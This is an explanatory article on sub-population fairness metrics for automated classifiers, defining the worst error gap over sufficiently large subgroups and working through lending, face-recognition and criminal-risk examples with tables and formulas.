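# Sub-population fairness metrics: measuring the worst error gap over all sufficiently large subgroups

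## Error rates, sensitive groups and what averages hide

A sub-population fairness metric measures how unevenly an automated decision system's errors fall across a population. It takes an ordinary measure of disparity, such as the difference in error rates between two racial groups, and finds its largest value over all sufficiently large parts of the population. Machine learning researchers turned to such metrics in the late 2010s because a system can have similar error rates for men and women, and for Black and white people, and still fail badly for one combination of gender and race.

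### Classifiers and their errors

Each system at issue is a classifier, written h, which takes facts about a person (the features) and returns one of a few possible answers. A bank's classifier might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history and return "approve" or "refuse". Developers usually build a classifier by running a learning algorithm on past cases whose right answer, called the label, they know. In lending, the label is whether the applicant would pay the loan back. The classifier misclassifies a person when its answer differs from the label.

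Approval is the positive answer, so approving someone who then defaults is a false positive, and refusing someone who would have repaid is a false negative. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 800 would repay. The bank approves 700 of those 800 and 50 of the 200 who would default, so it makes 100 false negatives and 50 false positives, or 150 mistakes in total. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, set out five error rates, which differ in whom they count.

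| Rate | Mistakes as a share of | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate | all applicants | 150 of 1,000, or 15% |
| False negative rate | applicants who would repay | 100 of 800, or 12.5% |
| False positive rate | applicants who would default | 50 of 200, or 25% |
| False discovery rate | applicants the bank approves | 50 of 750, or 6.7% |
| False omission rate | applicants the bank refuses | 100 of 250, or 40% |

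The misclassification rate counts false positives and false negatives equally, but sometimes one kind of mistake matters more. Zafar and colleagues suggest that when a court decides whether to jail someone before trial, the false positive rate may be the one to equalize, since it may be more acceptable to release a guilty person than to jail an innocent one. In lending, they would look at false negatives, which are deserving applicants the bank turns away. Two groups can have the same misclassification rate even when the bank wrongly refuses members of one and wrongly approves members of the other.

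All five rates require trustworthy labels. A bank rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and records of past lending or hiring decisions may reflect the prejudices of the people who made them. If those decisions are used as labels, the error rates measure only how often a classifier disagrees with them.

### Parity between groups

A sensitive attribute, written S, is a characteristic, such as race or gender, that raises concerns about unequal treatment. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from the protected ground, the category named in anti-discrimination law. The sensitive attribute is only the representation of that category in data, and it may be missing or just a guess or a proxy.

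Deleting S from the classifier's inputs does not settle the matter, because other features often give it away. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features redundant encodings. So an auditor, the person or algorithm that looks for disparities, needs S even when the classifier never sees it. With S in hand the auditor can compute the aggregate gap, the absolute difference in misclassification rates between two groups over the whole population:

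aggregate gap = | P(h(X) ≠ Y given S = s) − P(h(X) ≠ Y given S ≠ s) |

X stands for a person's features and Y for the label. If the bank misclassifies 18% of Black applicants and 12% of white applicants, the aggregate gap is 6 percentage points. Aggregate parity holds when this gap is zero or below some tolerance.

Another criterion, demographic parity, requires equal approval rates across groups. Hardt and colleagues object that a bank could achieve it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, so long as the percentages match. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the two groups repay at different rates. Their own criteria use the label. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates (the share of good payers whom the bank approves). Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates,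 so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to.

These demands can conflict. The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer answered that a given score predicted reoffending equally well in both groups. Both statements can be true, as Grazioso and colleagues explain, because the two groups had different base rates of reoffending. A subgroup metric does not resolve this conflict, because its user still has to decide which statistic matters before looking for the subgroup where it is worst.

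### Two attributes at once

Suppose 400 people apply to the bank: 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women. All 400 would repay, so every refusal is a mistake. The classifier approves every Black man and every white woman and refuses everyone else, which gives the following misclassification rates.

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 0% | 100% | 50% |
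| White applicants | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both races together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who checks race finds 100 mistakes among 200 Black applicants and 100 among 200 white applicants. A check on gender gives the same result, so both aggregate gaps are zero. The bank satisfies marginal fairness, which is parity for each sensitive attribute taken separately, even though it refuses every Black woman who applies. The racial gap is 100 percentage points among women and 100 points in the opposite direction among men, so the two cancel in the totals.

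The pattern comes from Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), who named it in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* after the drawing of electoral districts to fix a result in advance. In their version, the disparity is in approval rates, and whether an applicant would repay is a coin flip unrelated to race or gender. The bank approves all the Black men and white women and refuses everyone else. It is therefore wrong about half the people in each of the four combinations of race and gender, and the misclassification rate is 50% in every one. The false positive rate is 100% for Black men and white women and 0% for everyone else, so an auditor who compares subgroups will find the disparity only by checking the right rate.

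Checking error rates separately by race and by gender can miss large gaps between subgroups. Let BM, BW, WM and WW be the error rates of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, with all four groups the same size. Equal error across the races means BM + BW = WM + WW. Equal error across the genders means BM + WM = BW + WW. Adding the equations gives BM = WW, and subtracting them gives BW = WM. Neither equation limits the difference between BM and BW, which can be anything from zero to 100 percentage points. For example, a bank that misclassifies 5% of Black men and white women, and 15% of Black women and white men, has a 10% error rate for each race and each gender.

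Such gaps can arise without anyone intending them. In their August 2018 follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues trained classifiers on four real datasets about crime, law students, school performance and income. They equalized false positive rates for each sensitive attribute separately, then searched for subgroups defined by several attributes at once, and often found substantial violations. The datasets were small (396 to 2,053 records) and the team measured the gaps on the same records it had used for training, so the exact sizes of the gaps warrant some caution.

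### Where the concern with combinations comes from

Lawyers had met the problem decades earlier. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) examined how American courts handled discrimination claims by Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors* (1976), five Black women challenged the company's seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a seniority-based layoff. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women, all of them white, before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another case against the same employer. It refused to consider race and sex together, and objected to new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

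Crenshaw called the reasoning behind such rulings a "single-axis framework" and compared discrimination to traffic at an intersection, where cars from any direction, or from several at once, can cause an accident. Black women may suffer discrimination as women, as Black people, through both effects together, or specifically as Black women, and that last harm is not the sum of the others. Groups defined by several sensitive attributes have since been called intersectional groups. The article also discusses *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, in which the court confined the plaintiff to statistics about Black women alone, and there were too few of them to prove anything. The same problem arises whenever a population is divided finely enough.

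*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) was the audit that brought intersectional groups to wide attention in machine learning. It tested three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing face datasets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new one of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by skin type on a scale that dermatologists use. The error rates from 2017 were as follows:

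| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Buolamwini and Gebru label these figures as one minus the positive predictive value. However, the Microsoft and IBM figures, weighted by group size, add up to the overall error rate, as misclassification rates should. The Face++ figures add up to about 9.2% instead of 10.0%, so they are slightly inconsistent. Unlike the imaginary bank, the services already showed gaps on each attribute alone. The Face++ gap between darker and lighter faces was 11.8 points overall, but 28.5 points among women and almost zero among men. The two disadvantages also do not simply add. Microsoft's error rates were 0% for lighter-skinned men, 6.0%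 for darker-skinned men and 1.7% for lighter-skinned women. If the effects were separate, we would expect a rate near 8% for darker-skinned women, but it was 20.8%. By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions, and the error rate had fallen most for darker-skinned women.

Recent examples come from hiring. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan of software that retrieves résumés. The software favored names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons and disadvantaged Black men most. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) used the impact ratio, one group's success rate divided by another's, which under an American rule of thumb should not fall below four-fifths. GPT-4o had almost equal success rates for men and women but showed a substantial racial disparity.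 When the study combined race and gender, every language model it tested fell below four-fifths. The study also presents a specialized hiring product as the better choice, so its comparison between products needs more caution than the pattern within the language models. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that a version of Gemini marked down only Black men in one setting, but the result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so it could be chance.

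### Between a few groups and each individual

Because averages over large groups can mislead, one response is to compare individuals instead. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) formalized individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand receive similar treatment. The classifier may be partly random, so that each applicant has some probability of approval. A function d gives the distance between any two applicants, and their approval probabilities may differ by no more than that distance. If d is 0.05 and one applicant has a 70% chance of a loan, the other must have between a 65% and a 75% chance.

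To use d, someone has to decide how alike two applicants are, and most disagreement about fair lending is over that question. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying access to such a measure is among the hardest parts of their approach, and imagine a regulator imposing one or a civil rights organization proposing it. Parity between named groups requires only labels and group membership, but it guarantees individuals little. Kearns and colleagues write in their follow-up that constraints on averages over large populations "promise essentially nothing" about the treatment of any one person.

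Subgroup fairness is a compromise between these positions. For misclassification rates, *Ex-Ante Assessment of Discrimination in Dataset* (Vasquez, Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2022) defines the measure as the largest gap between demographic groups within any subgroup G whose share of the population, P(G), is at least some minimum γ. In the bank example, women are half of all applicants, so the racial gap among women counts when γ is 0.5 or lower. The worst-subgroup gap is then 100 points, although the aggregate gap is zero. The worst-subgroup gap can never be smaller than the aggregate gap, because the whole population is itself an allowed subgroup. The minimum size, together with limits on which subsets count, prevents an auditor from treating a collection of the classifier's mistakes as a subgroup.

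How close this comes to individual fairness depends on γ and on which subgroups are allowed. When γ is 1, only the aggregate gap remains. As γ falls and more subgroups are allowed, the requirement moves closer to fairness for each person, without anyone having to define a measure of similarity between people. Researchers differ in which subgroups they check. Grazioso and colleagues use only the explicit combinations of sensitive attributes, whereas *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) searches a family of such combinations for the one with the largest discrepancy. Even under strict settings, the guarantee is statistical. A bank that meets the requirement can still wrongly refuse a particular Black woman, provided it does not wrongly refuse Black women much more often than other applicants.

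## How the worst-subgroup gap is defined and calculated

The worst-subgroup gap takes the formula for the aggregate gap, applies it inside one part of the population at a time, and keeps the largest result. With h for the classifier and G for a subgroup, the definition of Vasquez and colleagues is:

worst-subgroup gap = max over all G with P(G) ≥ γ of | P(h(X) ≠ Y given S = s and X in G) − P(h(X) ≠ Y given S ≠ s and X in G) |

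### Reading the formula

G is a subset of the feature space, defined in practice by a rule about recorded features, such as "women over 60" or "income under $30,000 and at least one missed payment". A person is in G if their features fit the rule. P(G) is the share of the whole population in G, counting all demographic groups together, and the condition P(G) ≥ γ excludes subgroups that are too small. The first probability is the misclassification rate among members of G who belong to group s, and the second is the rate among all other members of G. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a gap counts the same whichever side has the higher error rate.

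Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank and s stands for Black applicants. Of the 120 applicants who are women over 60, 40 are Black and 80 are not. The bank misclassifies 12 of the 40 and 8 of the 80, so the error rates are 30% and 10%, a gap of 20 percentage points. This subset has a mass of 0.12, so it counts if γ is 0.10 but not if γ is 0.15. If it counts, the worst-subgroup gap is at least 20 points.

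The formula is undefined when everyone in G belongs to the same demographic group, because one of the two rates is then zero divided by zero. *Multi-Differential Fairness Auditor for Black Box Classifiers* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2019) avoids this problem by assuming that members of both groups occur at every combination of features. An auditor with real data has to check this assumption and skip the subsets where it fails.

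In *Beyond Base Metric*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) distinguish two choices behind any such score. The base metric is the statistic computed for each group, here the misclassification rate. The meta-metric is the rule that combines these statistics into one number, here a maximum, which they find is the usual default in work on intersectional fairness. An auditor can replace the misclassification rate with the false positive rate without changing the rest of the definition.

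Here, γ is always the minimum subgroup size. Kearns and colleagues instead use γ for an upper limit on the size-weighted gap (a subgroup's gap multiplied by its mass), as does *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*.

### A calculation with thirty records

Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups*, a page of documentation for a software library that measures fairness, includes 30 made-up records that are small enough to work through by hand. Each has a decision, a prediction, a sensitive attribute with the values A, B and C, and a further feature with the values H and L, which we can read as high and low income. Taking C as group s gives these misclassification rates:

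| | Group C | Groups A and B | Gap | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 1 of 4 (25%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 45 points | 0.47 |
| Low income | 2 of 4 (50%) | 8 of 12 (67%) | 17 points | 0.53 |
| Everyone | 3 of 8 (38%) | 15 of 22 (68%) | 31 points | 1 |

If γ is 0.4, all three rows count and the worst-subgroup gap is 45 points. If γ is 0.5, the high-income subset is too small to count. The worst-subgroup gap then falls to 31 points, which is the aggregate gap, because the low-income subset is large enough but has a smaller gap.

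By default, Fairlearn compares the three groups pair by pair, whereas the definition compares group s with everyone outside it. Among high-income people, the largest pairwise difference is 55 points, between A (80%) and C (25%). The definition gives a gap of 45 points because it pools A with the better-treated B. With more than two groups, the auditor should therefore repeat the calculation with each group in turn as s. Fairlearn also returns one gap per income band, so the user has to take the largest and add the row for everyone.

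### What follows from the definition

The worst-subgroup gap is never smaller than the aggregate gap, because the whole population meets any minimum mass γ. It also never rises as γ rises. Every subset with a mass of at least 0.2 also has a mass of at least 0.1, so raising γ from 0.1 to 0.2 can remove subsets from consideration but cannot add any. When γ is 1, the only subsets left contain everybody, except perhaps a set of people with probability zero, so the worst-subgroup gap equals the aggregate gap.

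The same reasoning applies to features. If an auditor starts recording age, all the earlier subsets remain available and some new ones appear. For a given γ, adding features can therefore raise the worst-subgroup gap or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. Audits with different feature lists are not comparable, even at the same γ, because an audit with fewer features tends to make a classifier look better.

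If the worst-subgroup gap is 5 points, the aggregate gap and the gap inside every other allowed subset are at most 5 points. But even if the aggregate gap is zero, the worst-subgroup gap can be as high as 100 points, as it is for the bank that approves only Black men and white women.

These guarantees hold only if the whole population is one of the subsets, and some ways of choosing subsets leave it out. Suppose an auditor sorts people by eight yes-or-no attributes and checks only the 256 complete combinations. The average combination holds 0.4% of the population. If γ is 1%, there may be no combination large enough to qualify, and the auditor would then have nothing to report even if the aggregate gap were 20 points. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) warns that simply ignoring the subgroups with too little data does not ensure marginal fairness. The auditor also has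 to check the larger groups that the small ones make up.

Because the gap can only fall as γ rises, an auditor can also fix a tolerable gap and find the smallest γ that meets it. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) does this for a model's average loss (a general measure of how bad its mistakes are) and calls the result a certificate of robustness. A smallest γ of 0.03 would mean that every subgroup above 3% of the population is within tolerance, while 0.6 would mean that the classifier can exceed the tolerance even for a subgroup containing most of the population.

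### The gap as the average of a tail

Calculating the gap directly from the definition means searching every possible subset, and ten distinct combinations of features already give 1,023 non-empty subsets. There is a shortcut in one special case, when every subset is allowed and both demographic groups have the same distribution of features, so that each combination is equally common in both.

The signed gap δ(x) is the misclassification rate of people in group s with features x, minus the rate of everyone else with features x. It is positive where the classifier does worse on group s and negative where it does worse on the others. When both groups have the same mix of features, their error rates inside a subgroup G average over the same mix, so the difference between them is the average of δ over G. The worst subgroup is then the one, among those containing at least a share γ of the population,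 whose average δ is furthest from zero.

To push the average up, start with the people who have the largest δ and work downwards until the subset reaches mass γ. Adding anyone further can only lower the average or leave it unchanged. To push it down, start from the other end. The worst-subgroup gap is whichever of the two averages is further from zero:

worst-subgroup gap = max( CVaR_γ(δ), CVaR_γ(−δ) )

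CVaR_γ(Z) stands for conditional value-at-risk, the average of Z over the share γ of the population where Z is highest. It comes from finance, where it is also called expected shortfall. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) describes it as the "average loss in the worst 100α% cases", where α corresponds to γ. Li and colleagues apply the same identity to a model's loss. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020), which studies medical and social programs, has the closest match to the signed gap. Its variable is the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated people with the same features. The same algebra applies when membership of group s replaces treatment and misclassification replaces the outcome, and this does not require thinking of race as a treatment.

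A tail average also has what optimizers call a dual formula, which replaces the search over subsets with a search for one number, η:

CVaR_γ(δ) = min over η of { η + E[max(δ(X) − η, 0)] / γ }

To see why it works, we can take any η and any subset G with a mass of at least γ. The average of δ in G is η plus the average of δ − η in G. That second average can't fall if we replace negative values of δ − η with zero, then count the positive values across the whole population instead of only in G, then divide by γ instead of P(G), which is at least as large. Every η therefore gives an upper bound on the average of δ in every allowed subset. The lowest bound comes from setting η at the cutoff between the share γ of the population with the highest δ and the rest, and it equals the average of δ above that cutoff.

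### Five cells

Suppose the features divide the population into five cells of equal size, with signed gaps of +0.30, +0.10, 0, −0.10 and −0.30. The aggregate gap is zero because the five numbers cancel. The worst-subgroup gap depends on γ:

| γ | Cells in the worst subgroup | Gap with whole cells | Gap if a subset may take part of a cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | +0.30, +0.10 | 0.20 | 0.233 |
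| 0.4 | +0.30, +0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | +0.30, +0.10, 0 | 0.133 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | +0.30, +0.10, 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.8 | +0.30, +0.10, 0, −0.10 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | all five | 0 | 0.033 |
| 1 | all five | 0 | 0 |

The list is symmetric, so starting from the negative end gives the same values. The dual formula agrees with the table. At γ = 0.4, with the cutoff η set to 0.10, only one cell exceeds it, by 0.20, and the formula gives 0.10 + (0.2 × 0.20) / 0.4 = 0.20. Setting η to 0.20 gives 0.25, which is a valid upper bound but not the lowest one.

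The last two columns differ because a rule based on features must include or exclude whole cells. At γ = 0.3, one cell is too small, so the worst allowed subset contains two and averages 0.20. The tail average includes the first cell and only half of the second, which gives 0.233. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the two values are equal whenever a cutoff separates exactly the required share of the population, as it always does when the variable is continuous. Otherwise the tail average can be higher than the average of any allowed subset. Acerbi and Tasche also show that the tail average changes smoothly with the size of the tail, while the maximum over whole cells can jump. In the example, raising γ from 0.20 to 0.21 lowers the whole-cell gap from 0.30 to 0.20, but the tail average only to 0.29. An auditor with a few coarse cells should therefore report the gap at several values of γ.

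Some features let a rule divide a cell without changing its gap. For example, if the records include the day of the month on which each applicant was born, and the errors are unrelated to it, then "people in the second cell born before the 16th" is a subset with about half the mass and the same signed gap. With enough such features, the two columns agree. The subgroup that attains the maximum may then be an arbitrary set of people rather than a recognizable community with a grievance.

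*Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) gives a formula for calculating, from two tail averages, the average gap among people who are in the larger tail but not the smaller one. Each tail average is multiplied by its γ, and the difference between the products is divided by the difference between the two values of γ. For γ = 0.2 and 0.4, this gives (0.4 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.30) / 0.2 = 0.10, which is the gap in the second cell.

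The group the classifier does worse on can change with γ. Suppose five other cells have signed gaps of +0.40, 0, −0.20, −0.20 and −0.20. At γ = 0.2, the worst subgroup is the first cell, where the classifier does worse on group s by 40 points. At γ = 0.6, it is the last three cells together, where the classifier does worse on everyone else by 20 points. The definition gives only the absolute values, 0.40 and 0.20, so an auditor needs to report the subset and the direction along with the number.

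Even a large subgroup can have an average effect with the opposite sign from the overall average. Jeong and Namkoong give an example in which the effects at different points follow a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and variance 1. They state that the worst 90% of the population averages +0.184. The standard formula for the tail of a normal distribution gives about +0.095 instead, which is also positive.

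### What the recorded features leave out

Subgroups can be defined only by recorded features, and people with identical records may still differ. Kallus studies the effects of policy changes and shows that the worst-affected tenth of all people fares at least as badly as the worst-affected tenth that any rule based on recorded features can pick out. The difference between the two is at most the average standard deviation of the effect among people with the same record, divided by twice the fraction of people in the tail (here, one tenth).

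The bound also holds for signed gaps if the unrecorded features, like the recorded ones, have the same distribution in both demographic groups. Suppose the gap varies with a standard deviation of 5 points among people whose records look identical. At γ = 0.5, the worst-subgroup gap calculated from the records is then at most 5 points smaller than the one calculated from fuller records. At γ = 0.1, the limit is 25 points. The quality of the feature list therefore matters much more when auditing small subgroups than large ones.

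With five large cells, the auditor can count the mistakes in each, but the calculation is harder when records have dozens of features. Gitiaux and Rangwala point out that a sample then has a negligible chance of containing two people with the same features but different sensitive attributes. The auditor therefore can't observe δ(x) directly and has to estimate it with a statistical model. Jeong and Namkoong fit such a model on one part of the data and apply the dual formula to the rest, correcting for the model's errors. They then swap the parts and average the results. Li and colleagues do the same for a model's loss.

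### When the groups have different features

The shortcut depends on the two groups having the same mix of features, which real groups often lack. Two small cases show how far off the shortcut can be. In both, group s is half of a bank's applicants, and the only feature is whether an applicant has a long or short credit history. The table gives misclassification rates, with the share of each group in parentheses.

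| | Long history | Short history | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: group s | 10% (20% of group) | 40% (80% of group) | 34% |
| Case 1: others | 10% (80% of group) | 40% (20% of group) | 16% |
| Case 2: group s | 20% (80% of group) | 50% (20% of group) | 26% |
| Case 2: others | 10% (20% of group) | 40% (80% of group) | 34% |

In the first case, the bank treats people with the same history alike, so δ is zero everywhere and the tail average is zero at every γ. But most members of group s have short histories, which are harder to judge. The aggregate gap is 18 points, as is the worst-subgroup gap at every γ, and the shortcut would miss all of it.

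In the second case, the bank's error rate is 10 points higher for group s with both kinds of history, so the tail average is 10 points at every γ. The definition also gives 10 points for γ up to 0.5, because each kind of history covers half the population. Above 0.5, only the whole population is large enough, and its gap is 8 points in the opposite direction. The bank's error rate is lower for group s overall because most of its members have the long histories that the bank judges well. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

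The gap inside any subset is the sum of two parts. The first is the average of δ, weighted by the mean of the two groups' feature distributions. The second comes from the difference in mix, because a group with more of the hard cases accounts for more of the mistakes. The first case is 0 + 18, and the second is 10 − 18 = −8. Vasquez and colleagues bound the second part by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall in any one subset. That distance is 60 points here, so the bound is loose, but it shows that the shortcut is nearly exact when the groups are nearly alike.

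Gitiaux and Rangwala deal with the problem by weighting each member of group s in proportion to the ratio of the other group's share to group s's share among people with the same features. In the first case, members of group s with long histories get a weight of 4 and those with short histories get a weight of 1/4, so that both groups have 80% long histories. The reweighted gap is zero in the first case and 10 points in the second, matching the tail average. They note that such weights give unstable results in limited samples, and in practice they use a different technique to match the groups. Jeong and Namkoong's estimator also averages δ over one common population.

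Reweighting estimates how the error rates would compare if both groups had the same features. This can be more useful than the worst-subgroup gap, for instance when a bank wants to know whether it judges similar applicants alike, but the worst-subgroup gap counts the groups' different mix of features as part of the disparity. An auditor who reports a tail average should say so, because in the first case one number is 0 and the other is 18.

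### How a subset protects an intersectional group

When the sensitive attribute S is race, the formula for the subset "women over 60" compares Black women over 60 with all other women over 60. Anything that makes older women in general hard to classify therefore affects both groups.

The subset can also be defined by non-demographic features. In 2019, Gitiaux and Rangwala examined risk scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found a subgroup with little criminal history in which African-American defendants were three times as likely as similar defendants of other races to be rated high-risk for violent reoffending. They measured a ratio of ratings rather than a difference in error rates, but they also compared races within a subset, in this case one defined by criminal record. In 2022, Vasquez and colleagues used a different method and also found that the defendants for whom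 race was likely to matter most typically had short criminal histories.

This works only if gender and age are among the features that define subsets. Vasquez and colleagues write that subgroup metrics protect complex intersections of many sensitive attributes, but they define subsets using the classifier's inputs, which exclude sensitive attributes. If a bank removes gender and age along with race, no rule can pick out women over 60 unless other features happen to reveal them. At the bank that refuses all Black women, an auditor whose records contain race but nothing related to gender can examine only the whole population, and misses the disparity.

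The auditor and the classifier can use different features. Gitiaux and Rangwala suggest that an auditor may want to leave out an input such as zip code, which is correlated with race. Kearns and colleagues build their subgroups from protected attributes alone, so their auditor need not know what other data the classifier uses. The auditor's features should exclude S. If S is race, for example, including it would allow the subset "Black applicants", which leaves nobody of another race for comparison.

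Fairlearn handles this distinction with two separate settings. If a user enters race, gender and age band as sensitive features, Fairlearn gives one error rate for each combination. If the user instead enters race as the sensitive feature, and gender and age band as "control features", it gives the racial gap within each combination of gender and age band. The worst-subgroup gap requires the second setup. The documentation advises caution with control features such as income, because past discrimination may have affected which income band people fall into.

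A single choice of S does not cover every comparison. In the error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru found for Microsoft's face classifier, the gap with skin type as S is 19.1 points among women and 6.0 among men. With gender as S, it is 14.8 points among darker-skinned people and 1.7 among lighter-skinned people. Neither choice covers the comparison between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, whose error rates differ by 20.8 points. The two audits together still limit this difference, because it cannot exceed the skin-type gap among women plus the gender gap among lighter-skinned people, and here it equals that sum.

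The minimum mass applies to the subset, not to the intersectional group inside it, so groups smaller than the minimum can still be included. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, 1,000 of them are women over 60, and 10 of those women are Black. Black women over 60 have a mass of 0.001, far below a γ of 0.05, but the subset "women over 60" has a mass of 0.10 and passes. But one of the two error rates is then based on only 10 people, so a single mistake changes it by 10 percentage points. Fairlearn strongly recommends reporting the number of people in each group next to its error rate.

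## Choosing the subgroups, the comparison and the minimum size

To compute a worst-subgroup gap, an auditor must decide which subsets count as subgroups, what to compare, which mistakes to count and how small a subgroup may be. Researchers make these decisions differently, so two competent audits of the same classifier can produce very different gaps.

### Which subsets count

The subgroup family is the collection of subsets over which the auditor takes the maximum error gap. The broadest family contains every subset of the feature space, so it leaves nobody out, but on a sample it produces very large gaps even when the population has none.

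Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 applicants, 500 in group s and 500 outside it, and its classifier misclassifies 100 people in each half. The mistakes are random, so the true error rate is 20% for everyone. If no two applicants have identical records, an auditor can write a rule that picks out any set of them. One such set consists of the 100 misclassified members of group s and 100 correctly classified people outside it, and it has a mass of 0.2 and a gap of 100 percentage points.

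Raising the minimum mass hardly helps. If the auditor adds the other 300 correctly classified people from outside group s, the set contains half the population and still has a gap of 100 points. A set that leaves out only the 400 correctly classified members of group s has a mass of 0.6 and a gap of 80 points.

Kearns and colleagues describe this as overfitting a fairness constraint, since anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it got wrong. They therefore require a family with a bounded VC dimension, which is the largest number of people whom the family's rules can split in every possible way. The family of all subsets has no such limit. In 2018 they tested rules based on a weighted sum of 18 attributes. Those rules can split at most 19 people in every possible way, far too few to fit an accidental pattern of 200 mistakes.

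The table shows how many subgroups the usual families contain when every attribute has a yes-or-no value.

| Family | Example | Two attributes | Three attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete combinations | Black women over 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Combinations of any of the attributes | Black women of any age | 9 | 27 |
| Linear thresholds | People with at least two of: Black, female, over 60 | 13 | 103 |
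| All subsets | Any selection of complete combinations | 15 | 255 |

A linear threshold gives each attribute a number of points and includes everyone whose total reaches a cutoff. With race and gender alone, it can pick out every subset except two: Black men together with white women, and Black women together with white men. The gerrymandering bank approves one of these pairs and refuses the other. An auditor who uses linear thresholds can still find each of the four groups separately, but each is only half as large as a pair. Another option is a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each branch ends in a combination of conditions, and the depth of the tree limits the number of conditions.

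*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* prefers combinations to linear thresholds because a combination is a single group that people can name, which makes it easier to design a remedy, whereas a threshold may join parts of several groups. The drawback is that the auditor has to cut numerical attributes such as age into bands. The paper considers this acceptable because there is often a meaningful cutoff, such as age 40 in American employment. But if a classifier does badly for people between 35 and 45, a cut at 40 splits them across two bands and makes the problem look smaller in both. Linear thresholds are more useful when disadvantages add up, so that people with any two of them fare badly. Either family soon becomes too large to check by hand, since 18 yes-or-no attributes give 387 million combinations.

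Li and colleagues keep the family of all subsets, but they fit a model to predict the error and look for the worst subset in its predictions instead of in the recorded mistakes. In the 1,000-person example, nothing in the records predicts the mistakes, so a good model would predict an error rate of about 20% for everyone, and the 100-point gap would disappear. The limit on flexibility now comes from the model instead of the family. If the model is too simple to represent a subgroup's problem, the audit will miss it.

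The auditor must also decide whether to build subgroups from sensitive attributes alone or from other features too. Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, describe an imaginary population in which people vary in color, height and whether they wear a hat, and only color and height are sensitive. The predictor is wrong about everyone wearing a hat and about half of the population overall. Every combination of color and height has the same average error, so an audit limited to sensitive attributes shows no error gap.

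The features that define subgroups could include a short credit history or the job an applicant wants. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools passed bias audits and still discriminated by race and role. An audit that pools all jobs can miss such a pattern, because a bias against Black applicants in one role may cancel a bias in their favor in another. However, each added feature increases the number of subgroups and makes a gap more likely to appear by chance. An auditor should therefore fix the list of features before looking at the results.

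### What to compare

Vasquez and colleagues compare two demographic groups within a subgroup G. Kearns and colleagues instead compare everyone in G with the whole population. Li and colleagues report only the error of the worst subgroup, with no comparison. The worst subgroup can be different under each of these measures.

Suppose a bank has three branches, and half the applicants at each are Black. The auditor treats each branch and the whole bank as subgroups.

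| | Share of applicants | Error rate, Black applicants | Error rate, others | Error rate, everyone | Racial gap | Distance from the bank's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern branch | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 points | 7 points |
| Central branch | 20% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 points | 18 points |
| Southern branch | 40% | 35% | 15% | 25% | 20 points | 2 points |
| Whole bank | 100% | 27% | 19% | 23% | 8 points | 0 points |

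The racial gap is largest at the southern branch. The central branch, where the classifier does unusually well, is furthest from the bank's average. It still ranks first if we weight that distance by branch size, as Kearns and colleagues do, since 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 is more than 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. The northern branch has the highest error rate.

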